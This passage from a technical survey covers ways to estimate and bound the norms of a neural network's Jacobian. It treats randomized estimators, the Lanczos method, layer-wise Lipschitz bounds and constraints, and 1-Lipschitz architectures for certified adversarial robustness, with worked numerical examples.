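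*On r-to-p norms of random matrices with nonnegative entries* (2020) also proves a convergence rate, but states that it is not generally comparable with the ordinary power method's rate.

The Jacobian of a trained classifier normally has entries of both signs, so these theorems, which require non-negative entries, do not apply to it directly. Flipping the signs of whole rows or columns does not change any p→q norm, so the guarantees extend to any matrix that such flips can make non-negative, including every rank-one matrix. A two-class Jacobian has rank one after centring, so the iteration finds the centred matrix's norm in one step from almost any starting point.

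### TwINEst: estimating row lengths with random signs

Tsyganov and colleagues propose TwINEst (two-to-infinity norm estimation), a method for estimating the 2→∞ norm that cannot get stuck at a local maximum. The diagonal entries of JJᵀ are the squared lengths of the rows of J, so finding the largest diagonal entry identifies the longest row.

Reading the diagonal directly would take one product per row. TwINEst instead draws a vector X of random signs, one per output, computes JJᵀX with a VJP followed by a JVP, and multiplies the result by X entry by entry. Writing B for JJᵀ, entry i of this vector is

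B_ii + Σ_{j≠i} X_i X_j B_ij.

Each product X_i X_j is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the unwanted terms average to zero. TwINEst averages several such vectors, picks the position of the largest entry, and computes that row's length exactly with one more VJP.

For the running matrix, JJᵀ has rows (4, 3) and (3, 9). With X = (1, 1), the product JJᵀX is (7, 12), and multiplying it entrywise by X leaves it unchanged. The second entry is larger, so TwINEst computes the length of the second row of J and returns the exact norm, 3. Taking the square root of the largest entry would have given √12 ≈ 3.46. With X = (1, −1), the vector after entrywise multiplication is (1, 6), and TwINEst again returns 3, while the square root of the largest entry is √6 ≈ 2.45. Computing the row length exactly removes this error and guarantees that the result never exceeds the true norm.

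A single sample always suffices for two outputs, because the unwanted term is the same in both entries and can't change their order. With three or more outputs, the errors differ between entries and a noisy sample can favour the wrong row. Tsyganov and colleagues bound the number of samples needed. Let Δ be the difference between the largest squared row length and the next largest distinct one, and let s² be the largest sum of squared off-diagonal entries in any row of JJᵀ. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of random signs strays from zero, the average of k samples misses a given diagonal entry by Δ/2 or more with probability at most

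2 exp(−kΔ²/(8s²)).

If every error is below Δ/2, the longest row must come out on top. Adding the failure probabilities for m outputs shows that TwINEst returns the exact norm with probability at least 1 − δ if

k > (8s²/Δ²) log(2m/δ).

For the running matrix, Δ = 5 and s = 3, so the formula gives 18 samples for 99% confidence, although one is enough. The bound grows quickly as the gap Δ shrinks, but mistakes also matter less because the wrong row is then almost as long as the right one. Replacing Δ with a tolerance τ gives a number of samples sufficient to estimate the squared norm to within τ.

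In a test on random 5,000 × 5,000 matrices with Δ = 0.1, TwINEst gave consistently accurate results within about 400 iterations, whereas the formula gives about 6,000 samples for 99% confidence. The generalised power method didn't improve with more iterations. This fits the inequality above, since random rows in 5,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. TwINEst's samples are also independent, so they can be computed in parallel, while each power iteration depends on the previous one.

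#### TwINEst++ and the WideResNet test

TwINEst++ reduces the noise by handling the dominant part of JJᵀ exactly. It multiplies JJᵀ by a block of random sign vectors and finds perpendicular unit vectors that span the results. These become the columns of a matrix Q. It then splits JJᵀ into

JJᵀQQᵀ + JJᵀ(I − QQᵀ),

computes the diagonal of the first part exactly, and uses random signs only for the remainder. Each of the three stages (finding Q, the exact diagonal and the random samples) receives a third of the budget.

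The number of products it needs is at most a constant times

(‖J‖_F²/Δ) √log(2/δ) + log(1/δ).

Halving the gap therefore doubles the main term of the TwINEst++ bound, but quadruples the bound for plain TwINEst. The constant is unspecified, so we can't tell from the formulas where TwINEst++ becomes better. Plain TwINEst can do better when the off-diagonal entries of JJᵀ are small. If the rows of J are perpendicular, as in diag(2, 1), those entries are zero and one sample gives the diagonal of JJᵀ exactly.

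Tsyganov and colleagues also tested the methods on the Jacobian of a WideResNet-16-10, a wide convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100. They store the transpose of J, with 3,072 rows, one per input, and 100 columns. Their 2→∞ norm is therefore the 1→2 norm in this report's convention, the largest ℓ_2 length of a column of J, which is the relevant quantity for an ℓ_1 attacker. The estimate uses a random vector X with one sign per input and replaces JJᵀ with JᵀJ.

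In averages over 500 trials, TwINEst++ converged much faster than plain TwINEst, and the power method again failed to reach the true value. The convergence rate of TwINEst++ was consistent with the Jacobian's rank of at most 100. Once Q spans all 100 dimensions, the remainder vanishes and the diagonal is exact. But 100 backward passes would have produced the whole Jacobian, from which every column length follows. TwINEst++ therefore has little advantage at full accuracy on this network, and these methods are more useful when a few products are enough. In their training experiments, Tsyganov and colleagues use TwINEst with only five products, four of them in parallel.

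TwINEst could also estimate the largest ℓ_2 margin gradient, ‖DJ‖_{2→∞}, when there are too many classes to compute it exactly. Applying it to DJ only requires an extra multiplication by D or its transpose, which adds almost no computation. But every row of DJ contains the gradient of the correct class, so the rows can have large inner products, and TwINEst may then need many samples.

### Random projections for the Frobenius norm

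The Frobenius norm is easier to estimate because it comes from an average, not a maximum. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, apply the averaging identity from the first section to Jᵀ:

‖J‖_F² = C · E[‖Jᵀu‖_2²],

where C is the number of outputs, u is a random unit vector in output space, and E denotes the mean over all such u. One VJP gives one estimate. Hoffman and colleagues omit the factor C from one of their displayed formulas but include it in their algorithm.

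For the running matrix, u = (1, 0) gives 2 × 4 = 8 and u = (0, 1) gives 2 × 9 = 18, while the true value is 13. Over all directions, the estimate ranges from 5.2 to 20.8 with a standard deviation of 5.5. This estimate can be too high, unlike those from the power method.

The choice of random vector affects the noise. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization*, give the variance of uᵀJJᵀu as 2‖JJᵀ‖_F² when the entries of u are independent Gaussians. Random signs remove the diagonal's contribution and leave only

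2 Σ_{i≠j} (JJᵀ)_ij².

For the running matrix, the standard deviations are 15.2 for Gaussian entries and 6 for random signs. Cui and colleagues apply the Gaussian formula to the method of Hoffman and colleagues, but that method scales each Gaussian vector to unit length. Scaling removes the variation due to the vector's length, which lowers the standard deviation to 5.5. The reduction is smaller with more outputs. For a rank-one Jacobian with ten outputs, scaling lowers the variance by only a quarter.

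The error scales inversely with the square root of the number of projections. Training uses only the average over a batch, so errors on different images partly cancel. With 100 similar images and one projection each, the error of the average is about a tenth of that for a single image. Hoffman and colleagues found that training took about 1.3 times the usual computation for a small network on MNIST, and about twice the usual for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

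### The Lanczos method for the spectral norm

The power method keeps only the latest vector. The Lanczos method uses the same products but also keeps the earlier vectors, and finds the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any linear combination of them. Cui and colleagues use the Lanczos method to estimate the spectral norms of Jacobians, whereas Johansson, Strannegård and colleagues (2022) use the power method in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*.

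The calculation starts from a random unit vector w₁ in output space. At each iteration it does the following:

1. Compute JJᵀw_i with a VJP followed by a JVP.
2. Record a_i = w_iᵀJJᵀw_i.
3. Subtract the components of JJᵀw_i along w_i and w_{i−1}.
4. Record the length b_i of what remains, and scale it to unit length to get w_{i+1}.

After k iterations, the numbers a_i form the diagonal of a small k × k matrix T, and the numbers b_i fill the positions next to the diagonal. The estimate is the square root of T's largest eigenvalue. Finding that eigenvalue takes negligible time compared with the passes through the network.

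For the running matrix and w₁ = (1, 0), the first product is (4, 3), so a₁ = 4, b₁ = 3 and w₂ = (0, 1). The second product is (3, 9), so a₂ = 9. T therefore has rows (4, 3) and (3, 9). This matrix equals JJᵀ, so the estimate, 3.23, is exact. The power method gives 2.95 from the same start and two products.

In general, the estimate is exact only when the span of the vectors contains a leading singular vector. After a few iterations, the eigenvalues of T are usually approximations to those of the original matrix, although Cui and colleagues describe them as equal. In exact arithmetic, the largest eigenvalue of T is a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue of the original matrix.

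The extra accuracy of Lanczos adds almost no training time. Cui and colleagues compared it with the power method on a larger problem, the 3,072 × 3,072 matrix of a network's second derivatives with respect to its inputs. With 16 iterations, an epoch of training took 291.1 seconds with Lanczos and 290.8 with the power method. Lanczos uses more memory because it keeps the earlier vectors, but for a classifier's Jacobian these vectors have only one entry per class.

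Ten Lanczos iterations use 20 passes. This is more than we need to form the whole Jacobian with ten classes, but far fewer than we need with 1,000 classes.

### When backward passes are unavailable

Compiled code may provide the forward product Jv but no way to compute Jᵀu. Bresch and colleagues estimate the spectral norm in this situation by a random search. Given a unit vector v, they draw a random unit direction x perpendicular to it and replace v by the unit vector in the plane of v and x that J stretches most. They define

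a = (Jv)ᵀ(Jx) and b = ‖Jx‖_2² − ‖Jv‖_2².

The new direction is v + τx, where

τ = sign(a) · ( b/(2|a|) + √(b²/(4a²) + 1) ).

In the running example, if v = (0, 1, 0, 0) and the search draws x = (1, 0, 0, 0), then Jv = (1, 0), Jx = (1, 3), a = 1, b = 9 and τ ≈ 9.11. One step raises the estimate from 1 to 3.18. Each step needs only one new product, Jx, because J(v + τx) = Jv + τJx. The method stores only two input vectors and two output vectors.

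Bresch and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true spectral norm with probability one. Random search can still be slow with thousands of inputs, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that would help most. When automatic differentiation works, a vector-Jacobian product (VJP) computes that direction in one pass.

### Upper bounds that hold with high probability

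Products with random vectors can also give an upper bound on the spectral norm, with a small chance of error. Let g be a vector of independent standard Gaussians, and let g₁ be its component along the leading right singular vector of J. Then g₁ is also standard Gaussian, and ‖Jg‖_2 is at least σ₁|g₁|. Among five independent vectors g, at least one has |g₁| above 0.52 with probability 99%. So for any J, 1.92 times the largest of the five values of ‖Jg‖_2 is an upper bound on σ₁ with at least that probability.

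This bound is safe but may be far too large, because ‖Jg‖_2 is typically about the size of the Frobenius norm, which can be much larger than the spectral norm. The squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm, called the stable rank, is only 1.25 for the running matrix. Tsyganov and colleagues measured a stable rank of about 32 for their normally trained CIFAR-100 network, which means the Frobenius norm is more than five times the spectral norm.

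In *On Upper Bounds for the Matrix Spectral Norm*, Naumov, Rakhuba and colleagues (2025) propose Counterbalance, an estimator that uses a small number of matrix-vector products and lets the user choose the probability of underestimating the norm. They derive a rule for setting its parameter without knowing the matrix's singular values. The guarantee applies only to the Jacobian at one input, so it doesn't bound the norm at other inputs.

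### Choosing an estimator

With up to about 100 outputs, forming the Jacobian is often simpler than estimating its norm. For larger networks, and for norms that are hard to compute even when J is known, the following table gives a suitable method for each case.

| Norm | Method | Network passes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2→2 | Lanczos | one VJP and one JVP per iteration | never too high |
| 2→2, without VJPs | random search of Bresch and colleagues | one JVP per step | never too high, converges with probability one |
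| 2→2, when an upper bound is needed | Counterbalance | a small number of products | too low only with a chosen probability |
| 2→∞ and 1→2 | TwINEst, or TwINEst++ if J has low rank | one VJP and one JVP per sample, plus one product at the end | never too high, exact with high probability given enough samples |
| 2→1, ∞→1 and ∞→2 | generalised power method with many starts | one JVP and one VJP per iteration | never too high |
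| 1→1, 1→∞ and ∞→∞ | generalised power method with many starts | one JVP and one VJP per iteration | never too high |
| other p and q | generalised power method with many starts | one JVP and one VJP per iteration | never too high, with proofs of convergence for some non-negative matrices |
| Frobenius | random projections | one VJP per projection | squared norm correct on average |

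## Bounding the norm from the weights of each layer

The weight matrices give an upper bound on the Jacobian's norm that holds at every input, whereas most of the estimates in the previous section can be too low and each describes the network at a single input. Computing the bound requires no data, but in a deep network it can exceed the true norm by many orders of magnitude.

### The product bound

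The Jacobian of a ReLU network is the product W_L Φ_{L−1} ⋯ Φ_1 W_1, where each Φ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. For any matrices A and B, and any norm ℓ_r for the vectors that pass between them, the definition of the operator norm gives

‖ABv‖_q ≤ ‖A‖_{r→q} ‖Bv‖_r ≤ ‖A‖_{r→q} ‖B‖_{p→r} ‖v‖_p.

Multiplying a vector by Φ only sets some of its entries to zero, which can't increase any ℓ_r norm. The r→r norm of Φ is therefore at most 1, and applying the inequality at every layer gives

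‖J‖_{p→q} ≤ ‖W_1‖_{p→r₁} ‖W_2‖_{r₁→r₂} ⋯ ‖W_L‖_{r_{L−1}→q}.

The attacker determines p, and the output change of interest determines q. The hidden-layer norms r₁, r₂ and so on can be chosen freely, since any choice gives a valid bound. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) uses ℓ_2 for every norm and derives the product of the layers' spectral norms as the bound.

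The right-hand side doesn't depend on which units are on, so it bounds the Jacobian's norm at every input. It also bounds the network's global Lipschitz constant, the smallest Λ for which ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖_q ≤ Λ‖x − x′‖_p for all x and x′.

Other activation functions replace the ones and zeros in Φ with their own slopes. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives the steepest slope as 1/4 for the sigmoid, 1 for tanh and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. Twelve layers of GELU units therefore multiply the bound by about 4.3.

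### A two-layer example

Let W₁ have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let W₂ be the single row (1, 1). The network computes

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Its Jacobian is (2, 0) when both hidden units are on, (1, 1) or (1, −1) when only one is on, and zero when both are off. The largest norm over these patterns is 2 for both ℓ_∞ and ℓ_2 attackers. The table compares this worst case with the product bound for different hidden-layer norms.

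| Attacker | Hidden norm | Norm of W₁ | Norm of W₂ | Product | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_∞ | ℓ_∞ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| ℓ_∞ | ℓ_2 | 2 | √2 | 2.83 | 2 |
| ℓ_∞ | ℓ_1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ℓ_2 | ℓ_2 | √2 | √2 | 2 | 2 |

The all-ℓ_∞ product is twice the true value because it allows both hidden units to change by 2 at once. Their inputs change by v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂, whose absolute values add up to at most 2. Using the ℓ_1 norm for the hidden layer accounts for this limit exactly, but it requires the ∞→1 norm of W₁. That norm is NP-hard to compute in general, as is the ∞→2 norm in the second row, so only the all-ℓ_∞ product is easy to compute exactly for an ℓ_∞ attacker.

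### Choosing the hidden-layer norms

The bound can also differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function. In the running example, f₂(x) = 3 · max(0, x₁). The first weight matrix has rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0), and the second is diagonal with entries 1 and 3, so the all-ℓ_∞ product is 4 × 3 = 12 and the spectral product is 2.07 × 3 ≈ 6.22. Because 3 · max(0, x₁) = max(0, 3x₁), we can move the 3 into the first layer without changing the function. The second matrix is then the identity, and the products fall to 4 and 3.23, which are the exact Jacobian norms when both units are on.

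For a network with one output and one hidden layer, such rescaling can make every outgoing weight equal to 1 or −1. With ℓ_1 as the hidden norm, the bound is then at most twice the worst case over all patterns of ones and zeros. This is because the output contributions from the input change v that attains the ∞→1 norm of W₁ can be split into positive and negative groups. One group accounts for at least half of the total absolute contribution, and switching off the units in the other group leaves it intact.

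For deeper networks, a practical way to bound the effect of an ℓ_∞ attacker is to convert to ℓ_2 at the input, which loosens the bound by at most the usual factor of √n, and use spectral norms from there on. Suppose a network has 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and ten logits, with independent Gaussian weights whose variance in each layer is one over that layer's number of inputs. The product of the layers' ℓ_∞ operator norms is about 33,000, because every layer contributes a factor of 25 or more. Using spectral norms for the hidden layers and a 2→∞ norm for the last layer gives a bound of about 180, which includes a single factor of 55 from the conversion.

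For an ℓ_1 attacker, every factor in the corresponding chain is tractable. The factors are the largest ℓ_2 norm of any column of W₁, the spectral norms of the middle layers, and the largest ℓ_2 norm of any row of W_L. For an ℓ_2 attacker, the first factor is instead the spectral norm of W₁, and the others are unchanged.

### Why the bound grows loose with depth

The product bound is exact only if each layer maps the change it amplifies most to the change the next layer amplifies most, and no inactive unit removes part of it. Training usually does nothing to align the layers this way, and the overestimate from each layer multiplies.

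Even without activations, the bound can be far larger than the true norm. If ten wide square layers have independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/n, where n is the width, each has a spectral norm of about 2, so the product of their norms gives a bound of about 2^10 = 1,024. The product of the ten matrices has a spectral norm of only about 5.3, because the output direction that each layer amplifies most is almost perpendicular to the input direction that the next layer amplifies most.

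Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, increase the bound further. If the transformation φ inside a block has Lipschitz constant k, then x + φ(x) has a constant of at most 1 + k. With k = 1, sixteen consecutive blocks give a bound of 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Luo and colleagues derive a more general bound for networks with skip connections by multiplying the layer constants along each path from input to output and adding the products. They describe a block-by-block product as significantly tighter than this sum. But if each block's constant also comes from a sum over paths, multiplying out the product gives the same number. The block-by-block version is easier to compute, but it is tighter only if the individual blocks have better bounds.

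Attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different positions in a text or image, is a harder case. Standard dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. For ℓ_2 norms and inputs within a radius δ of zero, Luo and colleagues give a bound that they credit to Castin and colleagues:

√3 ‖W_V‖_2 · √(‖A‖_2² δ⁴ (4n + 1) + n).

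Here n is the number of tokens, W_V is the value matrix and A combines the query and key matrices. If δ and both spectral norms are 1, a sequence of 1,000 tokens gives a bound of about 122 for one layer. Twelve such layers would give a bound of about 10²⁵, even if every layer's input stayed within the unit ball.

### Global and local penalties

A penalty on the layer norms limits the network's sensitivity everywhere, including regions that contain no realistic inputs. Roth and colleagues consider this a serious weakness. They imagine an ideal robust classifier that is nearly constant within each class and changes sharply between classes. Its global Lipschitz constant depends on the sharp transitions, although its sensitivity at the data is almost zero. They therefore expect a global penalty to act mostly in regions without data, and prefer to penalise the Jacobian at the training points.

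A global bound has the advantage of applying to test inputs as well as training inputs. Yoshida and Miyato emphasise this because adversarial training and Jacobian penalties directly reduce sensitivity only around the training data, and Roth and colleagues accept the point. A global penalty also takes less computation, since one power iteration per layer serves the whole batch, while a local penalty needs passes through the network for each image.

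A classifier can be robust without a sharp transition. Suppose a classifier with one input must give a negative score at 0 and a positive score at 1. A steep step at 0.5 and the straight line 2x − 1 place the decision boundary equally far from both points. The line has a Lipschitz constant of only 2, and its score has size 1 at each point, so dividing the score's size by the constant gives the correct distance to the boundary, 0.5. A small global constant is therefore compatible with the best possible robustness in this case. In a deep network, however, the product of the layer norms may be far above the true constant, so reducing the product to the desired value can make the network much less sensitive than necessary. A bound for one neighbourhood can be tighter because some units can't switch there.

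### Penalising and projecting layer norms

Yoshida and Miyato add the following penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) Σ_ℓ ‖W_ℓ‖_{2→2}².

The gradient of the penalty ½σ² with respect to a layer's weights is σuvᵀ, where σ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix and u and v are the corresponding left and right singular vectors. One power iteration per training step, starting from the previous step's v, is usually enough to estimate u and v because the weights change little between steps. The penalty reduces only the largest singular value, whereas weight decay, which penalises the squared Frobenius norm, shrinks all of them.

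Penalising the sum of the squared layer norms also limits their product. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the product of L squared norms is at most the L-th power of their average. This weakens the objection by Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, that the Lipschitz bound is a product of layer norms, not a sum. The penalty also favours layers with similar norms, since dividing a large norm by some factor and multiplying a small one by the same factor can lower the sum without changing the product.

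Gouk and colleagues instead impose a hard limit λ on each layer's norm. After every training step, they replace W by

W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ),

which leaves the matrix unchanged if its norm is already within the limit. The Lipschitz constant of a network with d such layers is then at most λᵈ. They apply the method to the 1→1, 2→2 and ∞→∞ norms. The 1→1 and ∞→∞ norms are exact and take time proportional to the number of weights. For the spectral norm they use the power method, whose estimate may be too low, so a few iterations don't guarantee that the layer satisfies its limit.

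Dividing the whole matrix can also shrink some rows more than necessary. Suppose a layer has rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0, 0), and the limit on its ∞→∞ norm is 2. The division halves both rows, so the second becomes (1.5, 0, 0, 0). Projecting each row separately onto the ℓ_1 ball of radius 2 gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (2, 0, 0, 0), which also satisfies the limit and keeps more of the second row.

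These two papers mainly report accuracy on unperturbed test images. On CIFAR-100 with batches of 4,096 images, Yoshida and Miyato's penalty gave a DenseNet 69.7% accuracy, against 67.1% with weight decay and 63.9% with neither. With batches of 64, weight decay did better, at 71.8% against the penalty's 70.9%. Gouk and colleagues obtained the following percentage accuracies for a 19-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations using their mean and variance.

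| Constraint on each layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.45 | 64.17 |
| 1→1 norm | 92.05 | 69.32 |
| 2→2 norm | 93.25 | 70.19 |
| ∞→∞ norm | 92.79 | 68.94 |

All three constraints helped, and the choice of norm mattered less than having a constraint. On a wide residual network, the gains were below one percentage point. Neither experiment shows how well the networks withstand an attacker.

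Batch normalisation needs its own limit because, at test time, it multiplies each feature by a fixed number, γ divided by the feature's standard deviation. Its p→p norm is the largest of these numbers in absolute value. Gouk and colleagues constrain γ as well as the weights. *Parseval Networks*, an earlier method, doesn't constrain these layers, so it doesn't strictly enforce its Lipschitz constraint, as *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) points out.

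Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, keep the rows of each weight matrix approximately perpendicular and of unit length, which makes every non-zero singular value close to 1. After each training step, they apply the update

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

A singular value σ becomes σ + βσ(1 − σ²), so for small β, values below 1 grow and values somewhat above 1 shrink. In residual blocks, Cisse and colleagues replace the sum of the two branches with a weighted average. If both branches have constants of at most 1, so does the average, and the bound no longer doubles at every block. They also propose an ℓ_∞ version that limits the ℓ_1 norm of each row, but they test only the ℓ_2 version.

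### Convolutional and pooling layers

A convolutional layer is a large matrix that applies the same small filters at every position of an image. Let F_ij be the filter that connects input channel j to output channel i. Each row of the matrix contains one output channel's filter coefficients, so Gouk and colleagues obtain

‖W‖_{∞→∞} = max over i of Σ_j ‖F_ij‖_1.

The 1→1 norm exchanges the roles of i and j. Neither calculation requires the full matrix.

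The spectral norm is harder to compute. Yoshida and Miyato arrange the filters as a smaller matrix U with one row per output channel and compute its spectral norm, which generally differs from that of the convolution. For example, the one-dimensional filter (1, 1, 1) gives U a norm of √3, but the convolution multiplies a constant signal by 3. For the filter (0, 1, 0), both norms are 1.

For a stride of 1, the true norm of a convolution with k coefficients per filter lies between ‖U‖_{2→2} and √k ‖U‖_{2→2} if the image is large enough to hold the whole filter. The lower limit follows from applying the transposed convolution to a signal at a single position. The upper limit, which Cisse and colleagues derive for one-dimensional filters, holds because each input value enters at most k local windows. With 3 × 3 filters, ‖U‖_{2→2} can therefore underestimate the norm by up to a factor of 3 in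 every layer. Multiplying it by √k gives a guaranteed upper bound. Gouk and colleagues use the power method with the convolution and its transpose, which also accounts for padding and stride.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the ℓ_∞ norm. For other ℓ_p norms, the constant can exceed 1 when windows overlap. With 3 × 3 windows placed two pixels apart, one input can be the largest value in four windows, so changing it changes four outputs, and the constant is 2 for ℓ_2 and 4 for ℓ_1. Gouk and colleagues describe common pooling layers as having a constant of at most 1 for all ℓ_p norms, which is incorrect for max pooling with overlapping windows.

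### Layer penalties that depend on the data

Some penalties work layer by layer but take account of which units are active. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, proposes

(1/L) Σ_ℓ Σ_i φ′(z_i)² ‖w_i‖_2²,

where w_i is the weight row of unit i in layer ℓ, z_i is that unit's input and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. The inner sum is the squared Frobenius norm of Φ_ℓW_ℓ, the Jacobian of a single layer. In a ReLU network, this is weight decay applied only to the units that are on. For a layer with rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0, 0), the inner sum is 13 when both units are on and 4 when only the first is.

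Apart from the division by L, the formula is the same as an earlier layer-wise penalty that Yoshida and Miyato attribute to Gu and colleagues. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms at an input x bounds the spectral norm of the network's Jacobian at x. Like Roth and colleagues' penalty, DREG therefore constrains the Jacobian only at the training points and gives no guarantee elsewhere, but it avoids repeated passes through the network.

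Martnishn compared six training methods in 960 runs on small fully connected networks, covering image, text, tabular and heart-signal data. DREG had the highest average accuracy, 76.70%, followed by dropout with 76.55% and spectral normalisation with 76.43%. Training without regularisation gave 76.27%. DREG's advantages over dropout and spectral normalisation were not statistically significant (p = 0.19 and 0.18). The experiments include noisy labels and noisy signals but no adversarial attacks, so DREG's effect on adversarial robustness remains unknown.

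### Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz

If a network's architecture guarantees a Lipschitz constant, a developer can certify each prediction with a single forward pass. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, state that a network with ℓ_∞ constant Λ keeps its prediction under every perturbation smaller than

margin / (2Λ),

where the margin is the lead over the runner-up class and the 2 is the factor for q = ∞ in the earlier margin bound. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, print a condition that would certify a radius four times as large, which is incorrect.

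Limiting every layer's norm to 1 guarantees Λ ≤ 1 but restricts what a ReLU network can represent. For example, |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its ℓ_2 product bound is √2 × √2 = 2, so scaling the layers to meet the limit turns the function into |x|/2. Anil and colleagues prove that no other choice of weights can represent |x| within the limit. They show that a network must be linear if every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1, the activations are monotonic functions with slopes of at most 1 that act on each unit separately, and the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere.

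GroupSort is an activation function that divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. Its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which leaves every ℓ_p norm unchanged. With groups of two, a network can compute |x| exactly. The first layer outputs x and −x, GroupSort turns them into |x| and −|x|, and the next layer selects |x| with a weight of 1. Both linear layers have an ∞→∞ norm of 1, so the product bound is exact.

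Anil and colleagues also mix norms, limiting the first layer's p→∞ norm and every later layer's ∞→∞ norm to 1. They show that GroupSort networks under these constraints can approximate any real-valued function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ_p arbitrarily well on any closed, bounded set of inputs. The constraints are easy to check for any p, because they only limit the ℓ_{p*} norms of the rows in the first layer and the ℓ_1 norms of the rows in later ones.

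*Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) uses the same combination with p = 2 to approximate solutions of differential equations. It bounds the largest change in any output, and this bound must be multiplied by √d₁ to bound the Euclidean change of d₁ outputs. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a related approximation result for residual networks whose hidden width exceeds the number of inputs by only three.

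#### Certifying robustness against ℓ_∞ attackers

The restriction on ordinary activations is especially severe for ℓ_∞. Suppose a linear classifier with d inputs must separate the zero vector from the d vectors that have a single 1. Each of these d vectors is at ℓ_∞ distance 1 from the zero vector, so a radius of 1/2 is geometrically possible. But if the absolute weights sum to 1, at least one of them is no larger than 1/d. Switching that input from 0 to 1 changes the score by at most 1/d, which leaves a radius of at most 1/(2d) for one of the two points.

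Zhang and colleagues prove that adding layers doesn't remove this limit. They consider networks whose layers have ∞→∞ norms of at most 1 and whose 1-Lipschitz activations are applied to each unit separately. For every non-constant Boolean function whose output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, such as AND or OR, there is a dataset on which no such network can certify a radius above 1/(2d), where d is the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, as on MNIST, that is about 0.0006. A 1-Lipschitz function that compares distances to the nearest examples still achieves 1/2, so the limit comes from how these networks enforce the Lipschitz bound.

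The same networks can't approximate the maximum of their inputs, although the maximum function is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ_∞. An unconstrained ReLU network can compute the maximum of two non-negative numbers a and b as max(0, a − b) + max(0, b). The product of the layers' ℓ_∞ operator norms for that network is 4, while the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaces each unit's usual weighted sum with the distance ‖x − w‖_∞ plus a constant, where w contains the unit's weights. By the triangle inequality, the unit's output can't change by more than the ℓ_∞ size of the input change. A whole layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz in ℓ_∞, however many units it has and whatever their weights are. This would not hold for ℓ_2 distances and the ℓ_2 norm, because each of m outputs could change by the full size of the input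 change, making the layer's output change √m times as large.

One such unit can represent the maximum exactly. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and every entry of w is −1, the distance is the largest input plus 1, and the constant can cancel the 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that two layers of these units can represent every Boolean function. GroupSort networks with groups of two need a depth proportional to d for some of these functions.

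Training ℓ_∞ distance nets is difficult because the gradient of an ℓ_∞ distance is usually nonzero only for the input with the largest difference. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) describes training with ℓ_p distances for finite p, which give less sparse gradients, but the guarantee requires ℓ_∞ distances in the final network.

Zhang and colleagues' SortNet includes GroupSort and ℓ_∞-distance networks as special cases. Each unit sorts its inputs and combines them using one weight per position. Because full sorting takes a lot of computation and makes training difficult, Zhang and colleagues train a restricted version, in which the weights shrink by a constant factor ρ from one position to the next. This version still includes ℓ_∞-distance networks, since only the largest value counts when ρ = 0. For other values of ρ, random sampling during training gives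 an unbiased estimate of the unit's output, so no sorting is needed. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues reported that SortNet had higher certified ℓ_∞ robustness than earlier Lipschitz networks on several image datasets. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it also surpassed the best previous result of any kind, with 22 times less training time.

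## Bounding the norm over a whole neighbourhood of an input

To certify a prediction, a developer needs a bound that holds across the whole ball an attacker can reach, not only at its centre.

For example, suppose a classifier's margin is

g(x) = 0.3 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂),

which uses the two hidden units from the previous section's two-layer example. At x = (−0.1, 0), both units are off. The margin is 0.3 and its gradient is zero, so every operator norm at x is zero and the first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary is infinite. Yet the perturbation (0.2, 0.2) switches the first unit on and reduces the margin to zero.

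In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) observe that defences which minimise the gradient's ℓ_1 norm at the training points produce sharp curvature nearby, so the linear approximation is unreliable in the rest of the ball around each point.

### The local Lipschitz constant

The local Lipschitz constant of f over a region is the largest value of ‖f(y) − f(x)‖_q / ‖y − x‖_p over distinct points x and y in the region. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) shows that this constant equals the largest ‖J‖_{p→q} in the region, provided that J includes the generalised Jacobians at kinks. The generalised Jacobian at a point is the set of all limits of Jacobians at nearby differentiable points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For max(0, t) at t = 0, it contains every number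 from 0 to 1.

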